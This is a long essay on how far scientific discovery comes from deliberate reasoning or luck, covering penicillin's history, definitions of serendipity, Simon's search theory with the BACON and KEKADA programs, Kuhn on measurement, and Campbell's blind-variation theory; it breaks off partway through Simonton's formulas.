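# How much of scientific discovery comes from deliberate reasoning and how much from luck

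## What counts as luck and what counts as reasoning

People who study science have long disagreed about how discoveries happen. Some hold that researchers mostly reason their way towards a chosen goal, guided by measurement and calculation. Others give much of the credit to accident, and to trials that nobody could have known would work. The answer matters for deciding whether to fund projects with stated aims or researchers who are free to follow their own interests, and for forecasting how much artificial intelligence will speed up research. Almost everyone cites penicillin, the first antibiotic, usually as proof of luck, but its history is much less clear-cut.

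### Penicillin, stage by stage

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, was growing staphylococci, a common kind of disease-causing bacteria, on culture plates. A mould got into one of the plates, and the bacterial colonies around it turned transparent and began to dissolve. In *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*, Fleming (1929) described this in a few lines and gave most of the paper to measurement. He grew the mould in broth and diluted the broth to find the weakest dose that still stopped the bacteria. A good sample worked at one part in 800. He also tested other moulds, including eight strains of *Penicillium*, only one of which made the substance. He suggested using it as an antiseptic. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, Fleming said that penicillin "started as a chance observation" during work on an unrelated academic problem, and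 that his only merit was that he did not neglect it.

Fleming could not purify the compound, and for a decade nobody else did. Then the biochemist Ernst Chain came across Fleming's 1929 paper at Oxford and proposed to his supervisor, Howard Florey, that they isolate the substance (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). Florey assembled a team in 1939. Norman Heatley grew the mould in quantity, Chain purified the extract, and Florey ran the animal tests. They infected eight mice with streptococci and treated four of them; by the next morning, only the treated four were alive. This was directed search, in which researchers work on a stated problem and use what they know to decide what to try next. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Florey (1945) attributed the later boom in antibacterial research to good methods and their co-ordination. Luck still played some part, because Oxford already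 had Fleming's mould. Florey's predecessor had asked for a sample years earlier to test a different idea, which failed.

The third stage was increasing the yield. In 1941 Florey and Heatley took the mould to a US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where researchers looked for a strain that would make more penicillin. The laboratory's contact at the Department of Agriculture, Charles Thom, had 1,000 *Penicillium* strains in his collection, but only one made any penicillin. The strain that went into mass production came from a mouldy cantaloupe. *On Serendipity in Science* (Copeland, 2017) notes that a laboratory assistant, Mary Hunt, picked up the melon at a local market, although people had sent in hundreds of samples from far away for the search. It is unclear how much better the strain was. Gaynes gives six times the output of Fleming's strain, while *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2016)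 gives 3,000 times the potency. Hunt worked in a laboratory that was searching for better mould, which presumably helped her see a rotten melon as worth bringing back.

Penicillin can be classed as luck or as reasoning, depending on whether one counts the chance contamination of Fleming's plate or the years of work that turned the mould into a medicine. Researchers came across the mouldy melon that gave them a more productive strain by accident, but they were already searching for better strains.

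Even the origin of Fleming's plate is disputed. As *The Penicillin Myth* (Blake, 2025) explains, penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls, so it kills growing bacteria but leaves finished colonies mostly unharmed. Later researchers who applied it to full-grown colonies saw no effect. Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist who had worked in Fleming's department, could produce a nearly identical plate by growing the mould first and adding the bacteria afterwards, but he set that explanation aside because no bacteriologist would knowingly use a mouldy plate. He then found that he could also start the mould and bacteria together if he left the plate outside an incubator, below 20 °C, for four or five days. He checked the weather records and found a cold spell that began on 28 July 1928, during Fleming's holiday. On Hare's account, the discovery needed a stray spore, a plate that Fleming had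 not incubated, and a well-timed drop in temperature.

The physiologist Robert Root-Bernstein gave a different account in 1989. Fleming had earlier discovered lysozyme, an antibacterial enzyme in tears and mucus, and had spent years looking for it in anything he could get hold of, from egg white to snail slime. Root-Bernstein thinks he tested the mould for the same reason. Fleming's first notebook entry on penicillin describes a planned experiment and is dated 30 October, eight weeks after he supposedly saw the plate. Blake prefers this version, which needs fewer coincidences, though no notebook entry records the earlier lysozyme test either. If Root-Bernstein is right, Fleming was already looking for substances that kill bacteria when he happened to find a different one.

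### Three questions in one

The question of whether a discovery came from luck or reasoning combines at least three questions: whether the researcher had a goal, whether calculation or measurement guided the work, and whether the outcome matched the plan. A yes to one is weak evidence for a yes to the others, and much of the argument about discovery comes from people who answer one and believe they have answered all three.

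Take Paul Ehrlich, the German physician who, in the early 1900s, wanted a chemical that would kill a microbe and leave the patient unharmed. His method was to start from a substance with some activity, make derivatives of it, and try each. Salvarsan, the drug that worked against syphilis, was preparation number 606, and by Yaqub's account Ehrlich knew very little about how it worked. He had a goal and he reached it, but no calculation had picked out number 606 in advance. Penicillin's stages also give mixed answers:

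| Stage | Was there a goal? | Did measurement guide the work? | Did the outcome match the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleming's plate, 1928 | An unrelated one, by his account; new sources of lysozyme, by Root-Bernstein's | Mostly after the first sighting | No |
| The Oxford programme, from 1939 | Yes, to isolate penicillin and test it | Yes | Yes |
| The search for a better mould, from 1941 | Yes, a higher yield | Yes, by comparing strains | Yes, though the winning strain came from a fruit market |

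### What serendipity means

The English writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity", the usual word for lucky discovery, in a letter to Horace Mann in 1754. He took it from a tale about three princes of Serendip who kept making discoveries "by accidents & sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of" (quoted in Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context*, 2014). The princes notice odd details along a road that later help a man they meet who has lost his camel. Walpole's definition requires not only an accident but also the wit to make something of it, and the discoverer must not have been looking for what they found.

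The sociologist Robert Merton brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences in the 1940s. He used the term "serendipity pattern" for the experience of observing something unanticipated, at odds with existing theory, and "strategic", meaning that it gives the observer an occasion to develop a new theory or extend an old one. He thought this fairly common. He and Elinor Barber later wrote a history of the word, *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity* (2004), which found only 135 uses in print in the two centuries after Walpole coined it. Merton and Barber also argued that sagacity depends partly on a person's surroundings, and that chance favours prepared minds, particularly those of people who work where they often meet other prepared minds.

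Merton came to find Walpole's third condition too strict, since it rules out every discovery that somebody intended to make. The chemist Royston Roberts dealt with this in 1989 by splitting the term. He used "serendipity" for finding something valuable that one was not looking for, through an accident and the ability to see what it means, and "pseudo-serendipity" for reaching an intended goal by accident. His model example of pseudo-serendipity is Charles Goodyear, who had spent about ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat and cold when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove and discovered vulcanisation. By these definitions, the cantaloupe discovery was pseudo-serendipity. Fleming's plate was serendipity on either account of what he was doing, because he was not looking for penicillin even if he was looking for lysozyme.

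Yaqub collected 118 examples from Merton's archive that somebody had called serendipitous. He sorted them into four types by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and what sort of problem the discovery solved, and named each type after a writer on the subject.

- *Walpolian:* a targeted search solves a different problem. In 1897 Eduard Buchner wanted to extract proteins from bacteria for immunisation, and found that yeast extract with no living cells in it could still ferment sugar.
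- *Mertonian:* a targeted search solves its own problem by an unexpected route. Louis Daguerre had tried for years to bring out images on silver plates, and succeeded when he left one overnight in a cabinet with some spilled mercury.
- *Bushian*, after the American science administrator Vannevar Bush: someone with no particular problem in mind solves one that already exists. In 1844 Horace Wells saw a man under laughing gas injure his leg and feel no pain, and began to use the gas as an anaesthetic.
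- *Stephanian*, after the economist Paula Stephan: someone with no particular problem in mind finds a solution that has to wait for its problem. In 1903 Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, thanks to a dried film inside it. Only later did he hear about the injuries that flying glass caused in car accidents, and safety glass followed.

The Mertonian type is roughly Roberts's pseudo-serendipity. Yaqub admits that the boundaries between types are not sharp. For example, Constantin Fahlberg found saccharin during open-ended research on sugar that a sugar-importing company had set up, so the research could be seen as either targeted or untargeted. Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible, because Merton had often tried and failed to confirm such stories. His collection is therefore good evidence that lucky discoveries come in several kinds, but it doesn't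 show how common each kind is.

### Chance and skill in one process

All of these schemes sort discoveries by where in the discovery the accident happened. The philosopher Copeland thinks this puts too much weight on the moment of the accident. She argues that serendipity describes a whole process of discovery, which may take years and involve many people, and that chance and wisdom are parts of that process rather than rival explanations of it. An observation becomes serendipitous only once something valuable has come of it.

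Her best evidence is a case that Bernard Barber and Renée Fox described in 1958. Two scientists independently noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy after injections of the enzyme papain. Both were surprised and thought the effect worth pursuing. One eventually worked out what papain does to cartilage, while the other turned to different research and discovered nothing about the effect. Since they had the same accident and showed the same curiosity, the difference must lie in what came next. The history of penicillin includes a similar near miss. In 1897 a French student, Ernest Duchesne, reported that another *Penicillium* mould had therapeutic effects. Nobody took up the work, and he died a few years later.

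Some scholars divide a discovery into steps and classify each one separately. The psychiatrist John Cade discovered that lithium treats mania after noticing that it made guinea pigs lethargic, which he had not expected. He then ran a trial in patients, expecting it to work. Alan Baumeister and colleagues call the first step a serendipitous discovery and the second a planned one. Copeland objects that the guinea pig observation counts as a discovery only because the trial succeeded. She is right that the label depends on the later result. But splitting seems better for comparing cases, because whether a researcher had a goal at a given step does not depend on what happened afterwards.

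Her claim that luck and skill work together is harder to dispute. Suppose that in any year a researcher has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting a revealing accident, a 1 in 5 chance of noticing what it means, and a 1 in 2 chance of having the time and money to follow it up. The chance of a discovery that year is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%, and over ten years it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10%. Doubling either the chance of an accident or the chance of noticing what it means raises the ten-year figure to about 18%. Because the factors multiply, the result can't be divided into a share due to luck and a share due to skill. Working for longer also helps, which is roughly what the philosopher Rachel McKinnon means when she says that people can't make themselves luckier but can learn to stay in the game.

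### Why no single percentage can settle it

*Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) lists three estimates of the role of luck: 8.3%, from scientists' accounts of their highly cited papers; 17%, from a survey of over 3,000 researchers; and 33%, from a report on cancer drugs. These estimates measure different things. A career may contain hundreds of experiments and a handful of papers, and almost any career will include some surprise, while most single experiments may include none. A drug or an invention also results from many experiments, so the larger the unit counted, the more likely it is to include an accident.

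Whether a discovery counts as luck also depends on how much of its history is included. Yaqub points out that Goodyear's discovery looks like untargeted luck if we examine only the moment at the stove, but like a targeted search if we include the ten years before it. He also traces a chain from the bark used against malaria, through synthetic dyes and the staining of bacteria, to Fleming's plate and Hunt's melon, and counts eight lucky events in it. A table could list this chain as one serendipitous drug or as eight serendipitous discoveries, and neither entry would be clearly wrong.

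How much luck a discovery seems to involve also depends on who tells the story. Scientific papers leave out dead ends and tidy up the order of events. Some scientists play down an accident because they fear it will make them look less competent, while others turn it into a good story for a Nobel lecture. As Ross and colleagues note, people tell these stories only when they end well, so accidents that led nowhere are never counted.

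The last problem is that the shares of discoveries that depend on luck and on reasoning need not add up to 100%, and better records would not change that. Imagine 100 discoveries, of which 60 would have failed without an accident and 90 would have failed without expert judgement. Those figures add up to 150, so at least 50 of the discoveries must have needed both. If we found that luck played a part in 60% of cases, we still would not know whether reasoning played a part in 40% of cases or in all of them.

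Scholars have given three main answers to the question of which process contributes most to discovery. The first, which the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon did much to develop, is that discovery is a goal-directed search guided by heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search without guaranteeing success. The psychologist Donald Campbell held that all new knowledge starts from blind variation, meaning that people try ideas without knowing beforehand which will work, then keep the ones that do. The third view is that the individual matters less than the instruments and accumulated knowledge of the time, which determine what many people could discover at once and what nobody could discover yet.

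## The view that discovery is goal-directed search

Herbert Simon saw no need for a special theory of discovery. He thought that people find a law of nature by the same kinds of mental steps they use to solve a puzzle, only over a longer time, with more people involved, and often with a less definite goal. In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) admit that some goals are much more definite than others. The mathematicians who proved the four-colour theorem knew exactly what they wanted to prove, whereas Darwin's goal was little more definite than to bring some order to the variety of living things. But the three argue that scientists break a vague problem into smaller ones, which they solve by ordinary problem solving.

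### Search spaces, heuristics and stopping rules

The theory treats a problem as a search space, which is the set of possible answers together with the moves that lead from one to another. If the problem is to find a formula, the answers are formulas, and the moves include multiplying two quantities or dividing one by the other. Most search spaces are far too big for the searcher to check every answer, so the searcher uses heuristics to decide where to look.

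Simon and colleagues list three methods that work in almost any field. The simplest is to generate a candidate, test it and, if it fails, generate another. In heuristic search, the searcher uses the results so far to decide how to modify earlier candidates. In means-ends analysis, the searcher compares a candidate with the goal and makes whatever change should reduce the difference. Simon and colleagues call these "weak methods" because the methods require little knowledge of the subject. Experts have stronger methods for familiar problems, but nobody has an expert method for entirely new problems. A scientist doing revolutionary work therefore behaves much like a novice, with many false starts. The theory thus allows for plenty of trial and error, but it differs from Campbell's theory of blind variation on how far knowledge narrows the trials.

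General problem-solving methods, known as weak methods, may not get very far alone. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes this as the main lesson of DENDRAL, a program begun in 1965 that inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data. DENDRAL succeeded because chemists supplied detailed rules about how molecules break apart. In a later summary, *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?*, Simon gives knowledge a larger part, describing discovery as heuristic search combined with the recognition of cues that only someone who knows the subject will notice.

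A search also needs a rule for when to stop. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes a program that Gerwin wrote in 1974 to find the formula behind ten noisy data points. The program guessed one component of the formula from a pattern in the data, such as a steady rise or a regular wave. It then subtracted that component's predictions from the data and looked for a pattern in what remained. It stopped when it could find no more patterns. Simon suggested a looser rule for human scientists, that a problem counts as solved once they have a publishable report.

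Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, described discovery as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments, because researchers must choose both. A hypothesis suggests which experiment to run, and the result suggests which hypothesis to consider next. In one study, they asked 10 adults to list every hypothesis they could think of about how an unfamiliar device worked before letting them experiment. Participants who had not listed the right rule could still discover it, but only by generalising from their results. Schunn and Klahr (1995), in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, added two more spaces, one of ways to represent data and one of types of experiment.

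### BACON and Kepler's third law

The best-known test of the theory is BACON, a series of programs that Langley began in the late 1970s. Its name refers to Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to build up from observations. BACON takes a table of measurements and looks for a combination of them that stays constant. Its basic rules are short:

- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
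- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that as a law.

BACON treats each new quantity as another column of data, so it can apply the same rules to its own results. It also checks that a new quantity doesn't just reproduce an earlier one, as when multiplying D/P by P gives D again.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit the Sun, P. In the table below, D is in units of the Earth's distance and P is in years. The last three columns show the quantities that BACON's rules produce.

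| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Planets further from the Sun take longer to go round it, so D and P rise together, and BACON computes D/P. This isn't constant. It falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That isn't constant either, but it rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two:

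(D/P) × (D²/P) = D³/P²

For Jupiter, D³ is 140.85 and P² is 140.71, so D³/P² is 1.001. The ratio for the other planets is also within about 0.2% of 1. BACON allows for a little noise, so it treats the ratio as constant, proposes the law and stops.

By a rough count, the rules let BACON find a constant combination of D and P in three attempts, while trying formulas in random order would take about 16 on average. This count covers every formula that multiplies a power of D by a power of P, where each power is a whole number from −3 to 3 and the two are not both zero. Of these 48 formulas, only D³/P² and its inverse are constant. The gap widens quickly with more variables. For the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, the same range of powers gives 2,400 formulas, and random order would take about 343 attempts on average. BACON still needs only three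 new quantities, because it varies one condition at a time. It first finds that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature, then brings in temperature, and then the amount of gas.

Simon and colleagues added a few more heuristics to BACON and got it to recover Ohm's law, the law of refraction, and relative atomic weights. BACON could also introduce properties that were not in its data. For example, it used the accelerations of pairs of blocks joined by a spring to calculate a number for each block that behaved like its mass.

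In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1989) gave Kepler's data to 14 college students without telling them what the numbers referred to, and four of them found the law. The students mostly searched through possible functions, using heuristics similar to BACON's.

### Who chose the variables?

The obvious objection is that people had already done the hard part by choosing the two quantities that mattered and cleaning up the numbers. BACON received only the planets' distances and periods, not their brightness, colour or number of moons.

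The first version of the program BACON worked from three imaginary planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which its developers had made up to fit Kepler's third law. In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, the historian Heeffer points out that infinitely many formulas fit three points, including a simple quadratic, and suspects that the program found Kepler's formula because of the way its developers had set up its rules. But his quadratic doesn't fit the real planets, since it gives Mercury a negative period.

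Even the later data fit Kepler's law suspiciously well. In the table that Simon and colleagues printed in 1981, every planet except the Earth matches the law to at least four figures, but Jupiter's year is about eight days too long. Somebody probably calculated those numbers from the law itself. This matters little for Kepler's law, because BACON's rules also work on the real figures in the table above.

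It matters much more for refraction, the bending of light as it passes from air into water or glass. BACON received the sines of the angles, which supplied most of the answer, because the law is that the ratio of the sines is constant. For many centuries the available data came from the Greek astronomer Ptolemy, and Heeffer shows that they would have misled a program like BACON. As the angle in air goes up in steps of 10 degrees, Ptolemy's angles in water are 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5 and 50 degrees. The increases shrink by exactly half a degree each time. Ptolemy or a later editor had apparently adjusted the measurements to fit this pattern. A program searching this table would have found the pattern and stopped, without finding the law of refraction. Kepler spotted the same pattern in a medieval version of the table and concluded that its compiler had tampered with the numbers.

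Heeffer also denies that Kepler worked like BACON. Kepler believed that God had planned the universe on geometrical and musical principles, so he proposed ratios based on those principles and then checked them against observations. He had the necessary data for 17 years before he found the third law in March 1618. He then rejected it because of a calculating error and only came back to it in May. This account is plausible, but Kepler never explained how the idea came to him, so Heeffer is too confident when he rules out induction from the data.

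Simon and colleagues had anticipated the charge that the programmers had built the answers into BACON. They knew of no formal way to settle it, and said that one could only inspect the program for assumptions tailored to a particular discovery. They found few. The best support for their conclusion is that the same few rules worked in astronomy, mechanics, electricity and chemistry. Simon and colleagues also accepted that the suspicion would remain until such a program discovered something new and substantial, which AI systems have since done by quite different methods. Choosing the variables could itself be a search, as Schunn and Klahr's extra spaces suggest, but BACON did not do that search.

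BACON is good evidence that finding a formula is fairly easy once somebody has picked the right quantities and measured them well, but it is weak evidence about how scientists pick those quantities. Heeffer accepts that discovery is a kind of problem solving, and his alternative model also generates and tests hypotheses, but he disputes that the search usually starts from the data.

### KEKADA and the pursuit of surprises

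BACON couldn't plan a programme of experiments. Simon's next major example was KEKADA, which could, although a person still had to supply the results. It drew on the work of Hans Krebs, the biochemist who discovered in 1932 how the liver makes urea, the main form in which the body gets rid of nitrogen. Krebs added various substances to slices of liver and measured how much urea they produced. A little ornithine, an amino acid, raised the output far more than he expected. The explanation was a cycle:

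1. Ornithine combines with ammonia and carbon dioxide to make citrulline.
2. Citrulline combines with more ammonia to make arginine.
3. Arginine reacts with water to make urea and ornithine.

Since the last step gives back the ornithine, the liver can use a small amount again and again.

*Experimentation in Machine Discovery* (Kulkarni and Simon, 1990) explains how the program KEKADA searches Klahr and Dunbar's two spaces. KEKADA picks a hypothesis, proposes experiments to test it, and sets an expected range for each result. It might set a range of 2 to 10 units for the rate at which a mixture makes urea. If the measured rate is 20, KEKADA drops its current plan and investigates the odd result instead. It tries to make the effect larger, checks whether similar substances also produce it, removes ingredients one at a time to see which are necessary, and looks for links with other odd results.

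Their worked example, another of Krebs's discoveries, begins with the surprising fact that ornithine produces ammonia in slices of kidney. KEKADA first tries to magnify the effect and fails. It then tests other amino acids, finds that they also produce ammonia, and concludes that the kidney removes nitrogen from amino acids in general. To study the reaction more closely, it picks alanine, which is cheap and reactive. It switches to glutamic acid when that yields less ammonia than expected. Adding arsenite, which blocks some reactions, unexpectedly increases the ammonia, so KEKADA hypothesizes that a side reaction had been using some of it up. It tests glutamic acid and ammonia together and finds that they form glutamine, which the initial problem hadn't mentioned and which nobody had previously known to play a role in metabolism.

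KEKADA also rediscovered the urea cycle. Of its 43 heuristics, 28 did not depend on any particular field. Kulkarni and Simon think the program's close resemblance to Krebs is evidence for their theory, but they had taken its strategies from records of how scientists worked, so some resemblance was expected. It is more impressive that KEKADA could also work out the structure of common alcohol and rediscover magneto-electric induction. Kulkarni and Simon concede that it would not make a good experimental scientist, partly because real scientists use many more heuristics. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, where researchers have also simulated the discovery of the urea cycle, describes it as the first detailed simulation of an experimental discovery and judges earlier models too simple to capture how discovery works.

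KEKADA's main contribution to the argument is its treatment of accidents, which look like exceptions if discovery is a planned search. Simon made the response to them part of the search. His "surprise heuristic" was to find the limits of the surprising phenomenon first and then look for its mechanism. He counted Krebs, Faraday, the Curies and Fleming among those who used it. Fleming's 1929 paper, with its dilutions and its tests of other moulds, fits the first step well. Simon's theory also explains why people who know their subject benefit more from accidents. An event is surprising only to someone who expected something else, and that expectation takes knowledge.

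The theory doesn't explain where accidents come from. KEKADA was given the ornithine result as its starting point, and no heuristic can account for a cold spell in London in 1928. Noticing a surprise also doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it up, as the case of the floppy-eared rabbits showed. KEKADA always sets aside its current task to pursue a surprise, whereas a grant or an unfinished paper may hold a scientist back. The evidence also has a gap, which Simon acknowledged. He and his colleagues studied first-rate scientists and hardly looked at unproductive ones, who may have used the same heuristics and had no luck.

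### Two ways for numbers to guide a search

KEKADA's hypotheses are mostly about which substance turns into which, so a search can have a clear goal without being very quantitative. When numbers do guide a search, researchers can use calculation to decide where to look, or measurement to find out which of the things they tried worked best.

Neptune is the classic case of a discovery guided by calculation. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Simon and colleagues cite the two as searchers who knew exactly what they wanted. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune on his first night of looking, within one degree of Le Verrier's position.

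Even this discovery involved some luck. Both men had started from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the planets' distances, which puts the next planet at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Neptune is at about 30. Errors in the calculated orbits happened to offset one another in the years around the discovery, so the predicted direction was nearly right. A few decades earlier or later, the prediction would have been much worse. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident, which seems too harsh, since the calculation used the real disturbance in Uranus's motion.

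The search for the Higgs boson had less help from calculation. In 1964 Peter Higgs and other theorists proposed a field that gives certain particles their mass, which implied a new particle. The theory didn't predict the new particle's own mass, so experimenters had to rule out one part of the possible range after another. In July 2012 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced a particle about 133 times as heavy as a proton. The teams also had an unusually exact stopping rule, since particle physicists claim a discovery only if background noise alone would produce so strong a signal less than about once in 3.5 million tries.

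In other successful searches, nobody could calculate the answer from theory. The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had expected from published figures. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings, varying features such as the curvature and the ratio of length to width. Their measurements let them compare shapes without building and flying a glider for each one. Their 1902 glider, which had longer and narrower wings, flew well, and they built a powered version the following year.

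The Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen and hydrogen, came from both theory and mass testing. Fritz Haber knew from chemical theory that high pressure would increase the yield, and that heat would speed up the reaction but reduce the yield. He therefore needed a catalyst that worked at moderate temperatures, but he couldn't work out from theory which one would. The ones he found, osmium and uranium, were too scarce or too awkward for industry. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's group tested about 2,500 substances in some 6,500 runs by 1912, in a search much like Ehrlich's for Salvarsan. An early sample of Swedish iron ore unexpectedly worked much better than purer iron had. The group guessed that impurities were responsible, and developed a cheap iron catalyst by adding them on purpose.

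### Kuhn on measurement

The historian Thomas Kuhn doubted that measurement often leads to new theories. In his 1961 essay *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science*, he complained that textbooks print a theory's predictions next to the measured values, which misleads students into thinking that scientists derived the theory from the numbers or used them to decide whether to accept it. He argued that most scientists already have a theory when they measure something, and know roughly what number to expect. They need the theory to decide what to measure, to design the instrument and to judge how close a match is close enough. People who collect numbers without such guidance seldom find a law in them. Chemists, for example, had analysed compounds for years before Dalton's atomic theory led them to look for simple whole-number ratios between the weights of the elements.

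This is a serious problem for anyone who takes BACON as a model of science in general, and it agrees with what Heeffer says about Kepler. But "seldom" allows exceptions, and Simon and colleagues give two, Mendeleev's periodic table and Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Balmer found his formula in 1885 by looking for a pattern in the numbers, and nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr did in 1913.

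Kuhn also thought that measurement was very good at showing that something was wrong. Scientists can often explain away a vague mismatch between theory and observation, but a precise one is harder to ignore. Kepler gave up on circular orbits after his best model of Mars disagreed with the observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width in the sky. A numerical discrepancy also started the search for Neptune. In both cases measurement revealed a problem, but the researcher needed other ideas to solve it. This is consistent with most of Simon's theory, because a search that starts from a hypothesis is still a search. But it undermines the assumption that a discovery involving a lot of measurement must have come from the measurements.

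### Setting the problem, and failing to solve it

Simon's theory is clearest once somebody has stated the problem. To choose one, he advised scientists to look for a problem whose answer someone would care about and which they had some idea how to begin solving. He also advised them to have a "secret weapon", such as an instrument that their rivals lacked or a surprising result that their rivals hadn't noticed. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how people come to care about one question rather than another.

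AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to explore mathematics, came closest to being a program that set its own problems. Its only goal was to find interesting concepts. Starting from about 115 ideas in set theory, it arrived at the natural numbers, then the primes, and then Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But Lenat had supplied the criteria for what counted as interesting. For instance, a concept scored well if its examples were neither too easy nor too hard to find. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, still count curiosity and interest among the ideas that researchers must make precise before AI systems can become autonomous scientists.

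The theory must also explain why careful searches fail. One reason is that the answer may lie outside the space people are searching. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and in 1859 he proposed another unseen planet, closer to the Sun. Astronomers looked for this planet, Vulcan, for decades, but it doesn't exist. The discrepancy came from an error in Newton's theory of gravity, which Einstein's general relativity corrected in 1915. Le Verrier used the same heuristic both times, and nothing available to him in 1859 could have shown that it would fail the second time.

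Searchers can also miss an answer that is in their own observations or diagrams. James Challis, who was looking for Neptune from Cambridge, recorded it twice in August 1846 but did not recognise it because he had not compared his observations promptly. Heeffer reconstructs 11 ratios that Kepler tried and rejected when he studied refraction, using a diagram of light entering water. The right ratio was between two other lines in the same diagram. Kepler complained that he had been following "an almost blind plan of enquiry", although his method was sound and he had only failed to try the right pair of lines.

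A third danger is that researchers guided by a theory can miss the evidence against it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* describes computer simulations by Marina Dubova and colleagues in which artificial scientists who used their theories to choose experiments collected a narrower range of data. They rated their own theories highly and never found out that these were often wrong. Dubova does not recommend that real scientists choose experiments at random, and simulated scientists may be easier to fool than real ones. But the result is awkward for Simon's theory, because a heuristic that narrows the search can also make surprises less likely.

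## The view that discovery is trial without foresight, followed by selection

Simon's theory explains how knowledge narrows a search. The American psychologist Donald Campbell was more interested in what people do when their knowledge runs out. In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), he argued roughly as follows:

1. A discovery adds something that nobody knew before.
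2. If researchers knew beforehand that an idea would work, they would only be applying old knowledge. To gain new knowledge, they must at some point try ideas whose worth they don't know.
3. Most of these ideas will fail, so researchers need a way to test them and to keep the ones that pass.
4. The ideas they keep become knowledge, which can guide later trials.

Campbell wrote that real gains come from "explorations going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience" (quoted in Kronfeldner, 2009, *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*). He thought this was true of both animals feeling their way around and scientists testing ideas in their heads. Gary Cziko's chapter *Universal Selection Theory* quotes his claim that trial without foresight, followed by selection, is fundamental to "all genuine increases in knowledge".

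Campbell accepted that heuristics help. One of his examples was the Logic Theorist, an early program of Simon's that proved theorems in logic by keeping any step that made an expression more like the one it had to prove. In passages that the blog post *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) reproduces, Campbell called such rules "partial truths". They narrow the search, but they can't pick out the answer from what remains, so the remaining search is still blind. They can also rule out good answers. The Logic Theorist would miss "roundabout solutions requiring initial decrease in similarity".

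Campbell's followers argue that people learned these heuristics by earlier trial and error, and *The Principle of Blind Variation* extends this to every case in which people seem to know what will work. This may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because its supporters can trace any successful prediction back to some earlier blind trial. The origin of the heuristics also matters little to a working scientist. Fritz Haber could use the laws of chemistry to choose a high pressure without repeating the mistakes of the people who discovered those laws.

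### Blind does not mean random

Campbell gave two marks of a blind trial, which Simonton quotes in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. The trial doesn't depend on the conditions in which it occurs, and a correct trial is no more likely at one point in the series than at another, nor more likely than an incorrect one. A trial can have both marks without being random. Someone who looks for a lost ring by walking up and down a field in strips is following a plan, but the search is blind because they don't know where the ring is. Much of the BASF search for an ammonia catalyst was also systematic but blind to which substance would work.

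The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has been the theory's main advocate since the 1980s. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), he admits that he helped to confuse "blind" with "random" by equating them without justification. He also regrets calling the theory Darwinian, since Campbell's 1960 article didn't cite Darwin. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar theory in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*. Bain thought that for an inventor "the only hope of success is to multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments".

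In 2022 Malthouse and colleagues tested whether exposing people to random material made them more creative, and found no effect. This result doesn't count against Campbell's theory, which requires only that people don't know in advance which of their ideas will work, but it would be a problem for a theory that creativity comes from randomness.

### Simonton's formulas

Campbell never defined blindness exactly. Simonton tries to do so with three numbers, each between 0 and 1, that describe a single idea from the point of view of the person who has it:

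- *p* is the probability that the person comes up with the idea straight away. An idea with *p* = 0 may still occur to them later, after a break or a hint. The idea's originality is 1 − *p*.
- *u* is the idea's utility, or how useful it finally proves. It can be the share of the requirements that the idea meets.
- *v* is how much the person knew about that utility before testing the idea. Ignorance is 0, an educated guess is about 0.5, and full knowledge is 1. The surprise is 1 − *v*.

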